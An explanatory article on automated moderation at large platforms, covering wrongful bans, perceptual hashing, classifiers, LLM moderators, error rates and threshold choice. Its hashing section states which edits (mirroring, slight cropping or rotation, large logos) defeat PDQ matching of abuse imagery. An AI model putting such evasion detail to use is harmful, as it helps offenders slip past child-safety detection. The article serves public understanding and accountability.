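# Automated account bans and content takedowns on large platforms

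## What automated enforcement decides, and why platforms use it

Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and other large platforms rely heavily on software to enforce their rules about what people may post. The software searches uploads for violations such as scams, nudity, terrorist propaganda, copied music and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In automated enforcement, the software detects a violation and a penalty follows without a person deciding first. Penalties range from the removal of a single comment to account termination, the permanent closure of an account, which platforms also call a ban or disablement.

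On 24 September 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, shut down Toronto resident Jasmine Ault's 20-year-old Facebook account, her Instagram account from 2011 and a second Instagram account for her dog. She told The Canadian Press that she got no warning and could get replies only from Meta's chatbots (CP24, *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human*, 2026). *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites CBC News reporting that Meta told her the Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules" but never named the rule. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again. Public information doesn't establish whether she broke a rule or whether a person at Meta ever reviewed her case.

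### From upload to penalty

Ault saw only the end of the process, which starts when a user uploads something, such as a post, an advertisement or a file in private storage. Software checks the item and may produce a flag, which means that the item or account may break a rule. A flag has no effect until the software applies another rule, written by the platform's staff, that determines whether to remove the item, close the account or, in doubtful cases, send it to a reviewer. According to a passage from Meta's website quoted by CTV News, the software sends some items to a review team, which makes the final decision, and the software learns from that decision.

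Notice and appeal come after the penalty. Google emails or texts the owner of a disabled account "in some cases", according to Google's *Your account is disabled*; other owners find out when they try to sign in. If the flag is for child sexual abuse material, the platform also reports the user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house that forwards reports to the police. Google often sends these reports without an employee having checked the file, according to EPIC, an American privacy group.

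It is hard to tell how much moderation runs without people. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a record of each moderation decision in a public database. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) counted 630 million records from eight platforms for the second half of 2025, or about 40 a second. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated, roughly 154 million in six months. Meta marked none that way, although its own summary reports for the same period describe extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual while acting on posts the day they appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. TikTok's figure is probably the most informative of the three, but it doesn't show how much Meta or X automates.

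The same records show that platforms routinely act against whole accounts. More than three quarters of Meta's 237 million entries concern accounts, and most of those accounts are probably fake. In a filing under the EU's code on disinformation, Meta (2026) reported acting against 692 million fake Facebook accounts worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. The process exists mainly to remove bots, and it is rare for a real person to lose an account by mistake.

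### Matching, classifiers and fixed rules

Automated systems can make the decision by matching, predicting or simply counting. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach distinguish the first two in *Algorithmic content moderation*, and most platforms add the third.

Matching software compares an upload with a list of items that somebody has already judged. For images, it usually relies on a perceptual hash, a short code computed from the picture. Similar pictures get similar codes, so a copy with a watermark or a cropped edge still matches. YouTube's Content ID, which finds copyrighted music and video, also works by matching. The method can only find items that are on the list or happen to resemble something on it.

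A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely an item is to be forbidden content, such as hate speech or spam. People label thousands of examples as forbidden or allowed, and training extracts the statistical patterns that distinguish the two groups. This lets a platform catch material that nobody has seen before, but an allowed item can also score high because it shares features with forbidden ones.

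Fixed rules don't examine content. A familiar example is the strike count, which triggers a heavier penalty once an account has a set number of recorded violations, or strikes. Deadlines and caps are also fixed rules. Meta gives people 180 days to appeal a suspension, according to AARP, and Google reviews no more than two appeals for some violations. Even an accurate strike count can lead a platform to close the wrong account if some of the strikes were issued by mistake.

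Platforms can chain automated decisions together. A classifier flags a post, a rule converts the flag to a strike, and when the strikes reach a limit, the system closes the account. No step involves considering the account as a whole unless someone has built in a review.

### What the error figures mean

Platforms publish several error figures, and readers often confuse them. Suppose ten people each upload a photo, and one photo breaks a rule. The software flags two photos, the one that breaks the rule and a harmless beach picture.

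| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | A flag on something that breaks no rule | The beach picture |
| False positive rate | The share of innocent items that the software flags | 1 of 9, about 11% |
| Precision | The share of flagged items that really break the rule | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| Base rate | The share of all items that really break the rule | 1 of 10, or 10% |

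The software left eight of nine innocent people alone, but half of its flags were wrong. A company could truthfully publicize either figure. At the same error rates, the share of wrong flags rises as violations get rarer, and on real platforms they are much rarer than the one in ten in this example. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimated that adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07 to 0.08% of content views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, or about one view in 1,300.

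Meta now publishes its precision, the share of its removals that were correct, which was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in the first half of 2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave a slightly lower precision for that quarter, with about one removal in ten a mistake, and reported that fewer than one in a thousand of all pieces of content were removed by mistake. People post hundreds of billions of items on the two services each quarter, so the second figure allows for as many as 100 million mistaken removals per hundred billion items, though this is a ceiling and not an estimate.

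The published figures don't always match, either. Trujillo and colleagues found that in European filings for the second half of 2025, Facebook and Instagram reported 96% and 97% precision for their moderation systems, and YouTube reported 86% for user content. The filings may well measure something different from Meta's global figure. Meta's global figure also counts pieces of content, so it doesn't give an error rate for closed accounts, which someone like Ault would want.

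### The case for automation

The first reason platforms automate enforcement is volume. Two of Meta's services alone handle "hundreds of billions" of items a quarter. Even at 200 billion, the lowest reading of that figure, and ten seconds per item, reviewing them all would take about 750,000 people working eight hours a day with no days off.

If a platform waits for complaints instead of checking everything, some user has to come across each item first. Between October and December 2025, Meta removed 13 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content from Facebook and Instagram and found over 96% of it before anyone reported it, according to Meta's *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps*. Complaints about scams often arrive after the victim has lost money. Meta took down 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the share removed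 before any report at 92%. These are very large benefits, mostly to people who never learn that they were protected.

Platforms also use automated enforcement because it is fast. In March 2019 a gunman broadcast his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. Only a few hundred people saw the original stream, but Gorwa and colleagues recount that users tried to upload the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times in the next 24 hours, some with watermarks or other edits. Software blocked about 1.2 million of those copies before they appeared, and some 300,000 got through. Within hours, Facebook had added the hashes of some 800 versions to a shared database. This is the most defensible kind of automated enforcement, because people judged the video once and the software applied their decision to copies.

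Governments also push platforms to automate. Germany's NetzDG, a law on illegal posts, and the EU's code of conduct on hate speech gave platforms so little time to remove material that they effectively had to automate, in the view of Gorwa and colleagues.

Platforms also use automation to rely less on human moderators. Meta has long paid outside firms such as Accenture for human reviewers, but in March 2026 it announced that it would use fewer of them and more tools built on large language models, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Software is cheaper than people at this scale, and it can also spare moderators some of the violence and abuse they spend their working days looking at. Gorwa and colleagues point to research on how this work affects moderators' mental health, and note that many are contractors in poorer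 countries. Once a known abuse image is on a list, software can remove further copies without anyone having to look at it again.

The last argument is that the software does the job better. Meta (2026) reported that in early tests its newer systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older coverage was limited to around 80 languages. They also combine signals that look harmless separately but together suggest a stolen account, such as a login from a new place followed by a changed password and an edited profile. A Meta spokesman said that in general the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026). He added that Meta's older tools were responsible for all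 five wrongful bans that The New York Times had raised with the company.

So anyone who wants people to decide everything again has to expect more mistakes as well as more scams. But averages don't show how the mistakes are distributed. A software fault affects decisions everywhere at once, while a tired reviewer affects only one queue. Meta disclosed that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled its number of false positives. Averages also count all errors equally, although wrongly deleting a business is usually much more serious than wrongly deleting a joke.

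### What software can recognise and what it may do

That difference depends on the penalty. Lighter penalties include removing one item or showing an account's posts to fewer people. *Instagram thinks I'm doing meth* (Elvin, 2026) describes both. Instagram removed one of Elvin's Stories for promoting drug use, and her later ones fell from at least 10,000 views to around 800. She found out why when she asked Meta's AI help tool. A temporary block is more severe. Gábor Lukács, who runs a Canadian air passengers' group with over 266,000 members on Facebook, told Global News that Facebook shut him out for seven days without giving a reason, while the group continued without him.

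At the next level, penalties extend beyond the item that broke the rule. When an advertisement on Meta's services breaks a rule, Meta may restrict the advertiser's business account, Pages and user accounts as well as the ad. At the highest level, the platform closes an account and everything connected to it. Meta once removed nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts for sexualised behaviour towards accounts featuring children, then another 500,000 because they were linked to the first group, according to a statement quoted by Leader Spirit.

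How much a penalty takes away depends on the authority the platform gives its software, not on how sophisticated the software is. A program that compares images can establish only that two images have similar codes, but the platform can let that result hide a photo or close an account. Google reserves the right to terminate an account at any time and for any reason, with or without notice. According to a list compiled by Android Authority, one Google login can carry a person's email, photos, telephone service (Google Fi), payments and advertising income, so a single image match can cut a person off from all of them. Something similar happened to two fathers whom Google wrongly flagged for child abuse. EFF, a digital rights group, reports that both lost their email and photos, and one also lost his telephone line.

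The damage can also extend beyond the platform's own services. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported a freelancer's claim that Google disabled his account because it had flagged backed-up family photos, which also cut off his access to two job marketplaces, a payment service and his home security cameras. Nobody has confirmed his story, but it is plausible because other companies let people sign in through Google, and a disabled account can't be used to do so.

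Better image recognition would not prevent every wrongful ban. The Next Web reported that Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. If the hackers posted the material, the software may have identified it correctly, but the platform still penalised the wrong person. A rule that checked for a recent takeover before closing an account might prevent this kind of mistake.

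If an automated system must wait for a person to check before it closes an account, a real abuser keeps the account in the meantime. Meta nevertheless wrote in March 2026 that people would keep playing a key role in appeals against account closure and in reports to the police. That same month, it flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for fraud and deception. Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. She appealed, and a week later, The Next Web reported, Meta turned her down and told her she could not ask for another review.

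## How a system detects a violation

Detection methods differ mainly in how much prior information they require. The simplest can find only exact copies of files that someone has already judged to break the rules, while others can flag a picture that nobody has seen before or an account that has posted nothing forbidden.

### Exact copies

A cryptographic hash function, such as MD5 or SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and two different files practically never share one by accident. A platform can therefore keep a list of codes for forbidden files and check each upload against it.

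A system computes an exact hash from a file's raw data, so changing a single bit produces a completely different hash. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a study by Australian police and university researchers, reports that abuse images constantly change in this way as people share them. Someone adds a watermark, or an app converts a JPEG to a PNG. The picture looks the same, but its exact hash no longer matches the original's.

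### Perceptual hashing, step by step

A perceptual hash describes the picture as it appears on the screen. Facebook published its own algorithm, PDQ, in 2019, so anyone can check how it works. *pdq* (2026), an outside programmer's version of it, documents five steps:

1. Shrink the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
2. Throw away the colour and keep the brightness.
3. Smooth the result and shrink it again, to 64 by 64.
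4. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a mixture of wave patterns, and keep the strengths of the broadest ones in a grid of 16 by 16.
5. Find the median of those 256 strengths, then write 1 for each pattern above it and 0 for each of the others.

The result is a 256-bit code. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their codes differ, which is called the Hamming distance. For example, the short codes 10110010 and 10010011 have a distance of 2.

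Meta's documentation recommends treating two pictures as a match if their codes differ in 31 or fewer places. Meta's design paper, quoted in *gopdq* (2026), another programmer's version, leaves the threshold to whoever builds the system but reports good results at "30, 20, or less". The last step uses the median, so an ordinary picture's code has 128 ones and 128 zeros. Two such codes always differ in an even number of places, so the choice between 30 and 31 hardly matters.

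Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ, an image-matching program, on 225,887 images from ten child-abuse investigations. It still matched 99.96% of copies saved in a different file format, and adding small text had little effect. But it missed just over half of the copies with a large opaque logo in the corner. Cropping away less than 5% of a picture, or rotating it by more than about five degrees, was enough to break the match.

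Mirroring a picture defeats PDQ. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, found that a picture and its mirror image differed by about 127 bits on average, as much as two unrelated photos. PDQ can compute eight codes per picture, one for each rotation and reflection, but each extra code adds another chance of a false match. Even with those codes, PDQ recovered only about 55% of altered product photos in the benchmark *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), compared with 50% without them. So people can often evade a match deliberately, and the software will miss many copies that a person would recognise at once.

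Facebook released a video version alongside PDQ, and other fingerprints work on sound. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) notes that matching works even without the original image, so companies can share hashes of abuse images without sharing the images. But a company that receives only a hash can't look at the picture to check that it belongs on the list. If a harmless picture is listed by mistake, the system will flag every copy of it, however well the algorithm works. To guard against this, Google reviews every hash it receives before using it, according to Jasper's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (2022).

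### Why unrelated photos almost never match

For two unrelated, detailed photos, each bit has about an even chance of matching, so their codes should differ in about 128 of 256 bits, with a standard deviation of 8. McKeown and Buchanan compared about 50 million random pairs of Flickr photos and found an average difference of 128 bits, with a standard deviation of 8.2.

Two codes match if they differ in 31 bits or fewer, which is about twelve standard deviations below the average. If the bits were independent coin tosses, the probability of an accidental match would be about one in 10³⁷. A platform that checked a billion uploads against a list of ten million codes would make 10¹⁶ comparisons and could still expect no accidental matches.

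One of the 50 million pairs differed in 10 bits or fewer. McKeown and Buchanan had removed only byte-for-byte duplicates from the collection, so these were probably two versions of the same photo. When they compared 12.5 million random pairs of compressed photos, the closest pair differed in 64 bits.

### Plain pictures, grids and faces

The coin-toss calculation fails when pictures share a layout. PDQ discards fine detail so that it can recognise a compressed copy, so two pictures that differ only in fine detail will have similar codes.

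*MONET* (2026) used pHash, the older 64-bit algorithm that inspired PDQ, to remove duplicates from a huge image collection. pHash gave some unrelated images codes that differed by only one bit, including different patterns of horizontal stripes. It did the same for pictures of a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, because each showed a small object in the middle of a plain background and the code recorded little else.

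PDQ's longer code makes such accidents rarer. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* reports that PDQ made no false matches in a test of 1,000 pictures, each a different photograph of a listed product. But regular grids are harder to tell apart, because two grids with similar spacing have much the same broad structure whatever fills the squares. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the chat service Discord wrongly matched chessboards and Minecraft inventories with known harmful material in 2026, although the company hasn't named the algorithm involved.

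Along with each code, PDQ computes a quality score from 0 to 100 to identify pictures too plain to match reliably. The score is based on how sharply the brightness changes across the 64-by-64 version. A photo of a blank wall scores near zero. Its wave patterns are so weak that small differences in lighting or compression determine which ones are above the median. Meta recommends discarding codes that score 49 or less.

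The quality score probably does little to prevent false matches between pictures of grids. A chessboard consists almost entirely of sharp edges, so it should score well even though thousands of other pictures share its structure. An operator that uses only the quality score would need to add another check for such pictures, such as a list of common harmless patterns.

Newer matching tools replace wave patterns with descriptions that a neural network has learned, but they have a similar problem. *FineVision* (2025), a collection of training data, used a strict similarity threshold set by hand and still matched charts that shared a template but had different numbers. The same threshold missed some duplicate hand drawings.

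PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, is the most widely used tool for finding known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It gives each picture a 1,152-bit hash, and two pictures match if the numerical distance between their hashes is within a set limit. Earlier researchers suggested a limit between 150 and 175. Microsoft has never published the algorithm, so Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used leaked code to test it on 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. At a limit of 150, one pair of clearly different pictures matched. At 175, 32 pairs did. An equally large set of pictures without people produced no such matches at either limit. False matches between faces matter more because so many private photos contain faces.

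The European Commission has repeated an estimate that PhotoDNA wrongly matches no more than one image in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this to a 2019 report by Farid that doesn't explain how he arrived at it. They put the false positive rate on photos of faces much higher, at 0.001% to 0.03%, but the two figures count different things. Theirs is the share of photos that wrongly matched any other photo in the collection, so it grows with the collection. They estimate that at 100 million photos it would reach 0.5% at the stricter matching limit and 16% at the looser one.

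A platform compares uploads with a list, not with each other, so the false-match rate per pair is more useful. Among the collection's roughly 20.5 billion pairs, there was one false match at a limit of 150, and about one per 640 million pairs at 175. Against a list of a million similar portraits, the stricter limit would wrongly flag roughly one upload in 20,000. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single collision among posed celebrity photos, and neither researcher had access to real abuse images, but it is still far higher than one in 50 billion.

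The stricter limit also missed 24% of the near-identical pairs in the collection, and the looser one missed 18%. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* likewise found that the algorithm performs well on compressed images and poorly on cropped ones.

### Classifiers for material nobody has catalogued

A classifier can score a new picture that isn't on any list of known violating images. The software resizes the picture and passes the pixels through a neural network, which computes thousands of intermediate values that respond to edges, textures, skin, body parts and objects. A final step combines these values into a score, often between 0 and 1, for each forbidden category. Training adjusts the network until its scores fit the labelled examples.

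Google uses classifiers to look for new CSAM, which specialist staff then confirm. Confirmed pictures go onto the hash list, which makes later copies easy to find. If a reviewer wrongly confirms a picture, a doubtful classifier score becomes an entry on a list that other companies may also use.

The network scores a picture by what is in it, without information about who took it, for whom or why, unless somebody supplies that separately. A photo of a child's rash has the same pixels whether a parent took it for a doctor or a stranger took it for himself. More training won't solve this, because the network receives the same input in both cases. It can only learn which case is more common among its training examples.

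Text has the same difficulty. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI model had to choose which of two posts containing the same racial slur a moderator should review first. One appeared under the name "Tyra" with a profile picture of a Black woman. The model gave that post lower priority, reasoning that the slur was not the kind of hatred the policy was aimed at. A careful person would read the post in roughly the same way, but this approach is easy to exploit because anyone can choose a name and a profile picture. Files in private storage usually come with neither.

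Classifier mistakes fall disproportionately and repeatedly on people whose ordinary activities look like violations, such as nurses, parents of small children and journalists who cover wars.

### Signals from the account

Some violations can't be detected from any single post. A thousand accounts that all leave the same friendly comment within a minute are probably a spam operation, although each comment is harmless. Platforms look for violations like this by examining the accounts.

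An account's behaviour provides the most evidence, such as how fast it posts, how many strangers it contacts, and whether its habits change suddenly after a login from a new country. Platforms can also record an account's device and network address, and an advertiser's payment card. They then look for links between accounts, such as a shared phone, recovery number or card. A classifier can combine these signals into a score, or a fixed rule can act on a single link, for example by closing any account that shares a device with a banned one.

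These signals are hard for spammers to avoid, because running a thousand accounts from a thousand phones is expensive. But most of them also have innocent explanations. Families share tablets, students share a dormitory network, and an advertising agency may pay for dozens of clients with one card. A second-hand phone may come with its previous owner's record.

Companies also pass signals to each other. Through Project Lantern, Google and other technology firms share signs of child sexual exploitation, since offenders often move between services. This can expose an abuser whom no single company would have noticed, but it could also spread a mistaken suspicion from one company to the next.

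Platforms publish little about how accurate account signals are, partly because details would help people evade them. When Meta removed 500,000 accounts for their links to other accounts that had sexualised children, it gave no error rate. If 2% of those links were innocent, Meta wrongly removed 10,000 accounts. Discord's new age check, which sorts users by algorithm, is a milder example of judging the person instead of the post. WinFuture's *Discord-Altersprüfung* (2026) reported that the check made massive errors.

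### Language models as moderators

A platform can give a large language model a post and the written rule, and the model compares them and returns a label, often with a reason. If the rule changes, staff can rewrite the instructions instead of labelling thousands of new examples. Meta says, based on its own tests, that such systems make fewer mistakes than its review teams. Outside researchers have found good results on some tasks and poor ones on others.

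*BELLS-O* (2026) tested moderation tools on 1,400 messages to chatbots and 1,300 chatbot replies. One model, Mistral Large 3, classified 90.4% of the messages and 91.6% of the replies correctly. But 1,100 of the 1,400 messages were harmful, so a tool that flagged every message would have got 79% of them right. Almost all posts on a social network are harmless, so accuracy on this test is a poor guide to how many innocent posts the model would flag there.

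Detection is less accurate for hate speech on a real network. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested several models on tweets in a range of languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 could find most of the hateful tweets only at very low precision. The models were better at ranking, with about half of all hateful tweets among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Suppose 500 of 100,000 tweets are hateful. The top 3,200 would then include about 250 hateful tweets and 2,950 others. This ranking would greatly help a reviewer decide what to read first, but it is far too imprecise for deleting tweets automatically.

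The models did particularly badly in non-European languages, and they did worse in English than in several other European languages, even though English has far more training data. A platform that tests its moderation only in English can't assume the error rate will be the same in other languages.

#### Consistency

If two people post the same thing, they should get the same decision. Repeating a test shows whether a model gives consistent results. *BELLS-O* ran most of its tools five times, with randomness turned off where possible, and the standard deviation of their accuracy never exceeded 0.74 percentage points. This suggests that overall accuracy is stable, but individual decisions can still vary, since two runs can make the same number of mistakes on different posts.

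A model's agreement with itself across repeated runs can also vary by language. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had a model mark problems in AI-generated stories in five African languages, a task similar to platform moderation. Across three runs, the model agreed with itself on the type of problem about 89 to 91% of the time in four languages and 76% in Xichangana. But its marks hardly matched those of human readers. In Hausa, one of the languages where it was most consistent, it scored just 0.08 out of 1 on the strictest measure of agreement with people. A model can make the same mistake on every run, so rerunning it won't reveal the error.

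Different models agree with each other less than repeated runs of one model do. *xList-Hate* (2026) summarises several studies in which language models often disagreed markedly about whether the same content was hateful. On posts from the social network Bluesky, the models in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) usually gave the same label, but agreement was lowest on posts Bluesky had already moderated, where the decision matters most. When two models disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the same policy.

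Some of this disagreement comes from the rules themselves, and it would be unfair to expect software to settle questions that divide people. When people judged cases that one model had labelled rude and the other safe, they agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. *The Gray Area* (2026) found that Reddit moderators contradicted each other on one decision in seven.

Replacing the model can also change how a platform applies its rules. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested content that its researchers thought needed little or no moderation. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.4% of responses, while GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Refusing to answer is different from flagging a post, but the researchers also saw a single model's behaviour change over time without public notice. A platform that rents its model from another company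 could start enforcing its rules differently without changing them.

Earlier, smaller models were also sensitive to irrelevant instructions. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found that telling models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to adopt a personality type changed which posts they labelled as hateful. Larger models may be less sensitive, and companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so current error rates are probably lower, but people will still disagree about what a rule means.

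### How the methods and their errors compare

A diagram from Facebook's PDQ paper, reproduced in Hypha's *Similarity at scale*, ranks detection methods from exact hashes, which are strict and need little computing power, to machine learning, which needs more but can recognise far more. It makes sense to check the hash lists first and use the more demanding methods on whatever is left. Mistakes also get harder to recognise as the methods move towards machine learning. If a hash match confuses a chessboard with an abuse image, anyone who can open both pictures will see the mistake, but a reviewer who looks at a high classifier score has no second picture to compare.

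| Method | What it catches | How it errs | What the operator sees | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Identical copies of listed files | Misses any altered copy; flags harmless files that are on the list by mistake | A match that looks certain | A penalty for a file that many others may also have |
| Perceptual hash | Copies with small changes | Misses cropped or mirrored copies; matches pictures with the same layout | A short distance to a listed picture | An accusation that has nothing to do with the picture |
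| Classifier | New material that resembles forbidden examples | Flags lawful pictures that look similar | A high score and no original to compare | A penalty for a picture whose purpose the software ignored |
| Account signals | Spam networks, stolen accounts and returning offenders | Confuses people who share a device, network or card | A group of linked accounts | A closed account and no post to defend |
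| Language model | Posts that break a written rule | Varies with the model, the version and the language | A fluent reason that may be wrong | A plausible explanation, or a penalty for something others may post freely |

Missed violations rarely appear in records of penalties or appeals, because they lead to neither. To find them, a platform must have people check a random sample of all posts, including those its software passed.

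## Choosing the score at which the system acts

In March 2020, Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop people profiting from the pandemic. A month later, its software was blocking volunteers who sewed masks for hospital staff, while scammers' mask ads still got through. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek uses the episode in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) to show that a large platform will make both kinds of mistake with any rule it enforces.

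Someone at the platform has to choose the threshold, the score or distance at which the system acts. A looser threshold catches more violations and also penalizes more innocent people. Better software can reduce both kinds of mistake, but with its existing software, a platform can reduce one only by increasing the other.

### A billion photographs a day

In this invented example, people upload a billion photographs a day to a platform, and one in a million is abusive, which makes 1,000. The software catches 90% of those, or 900. It also wrongly flags one in every 100,000 innocent photographs, which comes to about 10,000 a day because nearly all of the billion are innocent. Only 900 of the roughly 10,900 flags are right, a precision of about 8%.

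If the engineers cut the false positive rate to 1 in 10 million and still catch 900 abusive photographs a day, false flags fall to 100 a day and precision rises to 90%. The software still flags 36,500 innocent photographs a year.

If b is the base rate, r the share of violations that the software catches and f the false positive rate, then:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The base rate matters as much as the quality of the software, as the same billion photographs show under different assumptions:

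| Base rate | False positive rate | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 900 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 900 | about 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 900,000 | about 10,000 | 99% |

In the third row, the platform still uses its better software, but on photographs where abuse is a hundred times rarer. This could happen if a company tests a tool on public posts and then extends it to private family backups. In the last row, even the worse software does well if the platform uses it only on accounts it already has good reason to suspect.

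### The risk to one user

Precision is useful to the operator, but a user would rather know the chance of a false flag on their own account. If each of the user's n innocent photographs has an independent probability f of being falsely flagged, the chance that none is flagged is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

If the chance of wrongly flagging a photograph, f, is 1 in 10 million, someone who uploads 5,000 photographs a year has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being wrongly flagged that year. If a single flag closes an account, this is also the yearly risk of losing the account by mistake. Over ten years, that risk grows to about 1 in 200. With software whose f is 1 in 100,000, the risk is almost 5% in a single year.

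These figures are averages, and each person's risk depends on what they photograph. If a couple with a new baby take pictures that are a hundred times as likely as other people's to trigger the software, their yearly risk is 1 in 20 even with the better system. Someone who photographs only landscapes may have almost no risk.

### What each mistake costs

Staff can calculate a threshold if they are willing to put a number on the harm of each kind of mistake. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the formula. Let p be the probability that an item breaks the rules, C_FP the harm of acting against an innocent person, and C_FN the harm of missing a real violation. If correct decisions count as zero harm, the system should act when p is greater than C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

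- If the platform acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
- If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN.

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN. Rearranged, this means the platform should act when:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold is 0.5 if a wrongful ban and a missed violation are equally harmful, and 0.99 if a wrongful ban is 99 times as harmful.

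The rule can also justify acting on weak evidence. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 0.1. Elkan points out that a bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, give the examples of a missed cancer and a missed bomb on a plane. But the false alarms in these cases are fairly mild, such as a declined card or a searched bag, and wrongly closing an account that holds 20 years of photographs is much more harmful.

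Whether to act therefore depends on the penalty as well as the evidence, and a platform can act sooner when it can undo the penalty. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an account is running a scam. If a one-day pause would harm an innocent owner about as much as a day of scamming harms the victims, the threshold for a pause is 50%, so the platform should pause the account. It should not ban the account permanently, because the threshold for a permanent ban is 99%.

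The hard part is deciding what to count as a cost. Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines and cites a well-known loan dataset whose cost table mixed real losses with missed profits. A platform would make a similar mistake, and set its threshold far too low, if it counted everything scam victims lose but only its own lost advertising revenue from a wrongful ban.

Outsiders such as courts can make it more expensive for a platform to restrict an account. In October 2026, Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat both presidential candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta denied treating them unequally and blamed technical errors. In its court filing, it listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction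 on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Ordinary users rarely have this kind of court protection.

### When a score is not a probability

The cost rule needs a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple and popular classifier, tends to give scores too close to 0 or 1, although it usually ranks items in the right order. Ling and Sheng describe a method that only requires the ranking to be right. Staff try many thresholds on examples whose correct labels they know, and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

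Training data can distort scores too. A random sample of posts would contain hardly any violations, so developers often train on a set with many more. Suppose half of the training examples were violations, and the classifier gives a new post a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. If only one in 1,000 real posts is a violation, the operator has to divide those odds by 999, which leaves a probability of about 9%. Elkan proves the general formula for this correction. An operator who skipped it and banned people at a score of 0.99 would ban about ten innocent people for every guilty one.

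A good average can also hide very weak cases. If 980 of 1,000 bans rest on a 99.8% probability of guilt and the other 20 on a 60% probability, the platform can truthfully report 99% precision. Yet it closed 20 accounts that each had a 40% chance of being innocent. The cost rule applies to each account separately, so those 20 bans were wrong decisions even where the owner turned out to be guilty.

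### Why errors cluster

The formula for one user's risk assumes that errors occur independently, but one faulty rule or list entry affects everyone who posts the same harmless content.

In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone, drawn to look like the national police crest. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it because it matched an image in one of the company's banks of forbidden pictures. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, found that Meta had been wrong to put the cartoon in the bank and that the software had also removed it from many other people's accounts. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. The Board also found that Meta didn't measure how accurate its banks were for each policy.

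A stricter threshold would not have helped, because the mistake was in the list.

Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that some teams were building ways to flag such entries for another review. It was also testing a "hygiene sweep" that would use appeals to find patterns in its false positives. This is sensible, since dozens of successful appeals about the same picture are strong evidence of a bad entry.

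Discord's wrongful bans over chessboard images were also clustered. Its chief technology officer said a bug had wrongly banned about 200 users over grid-like images in one weekend, and about 8,000 more since May over other harmless images, GMX reported. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* rightly called this a very small number next to Discord's more than 200 million monthly users, about one in 24,000. But the risk was far higher for anyone who shared one of those images.

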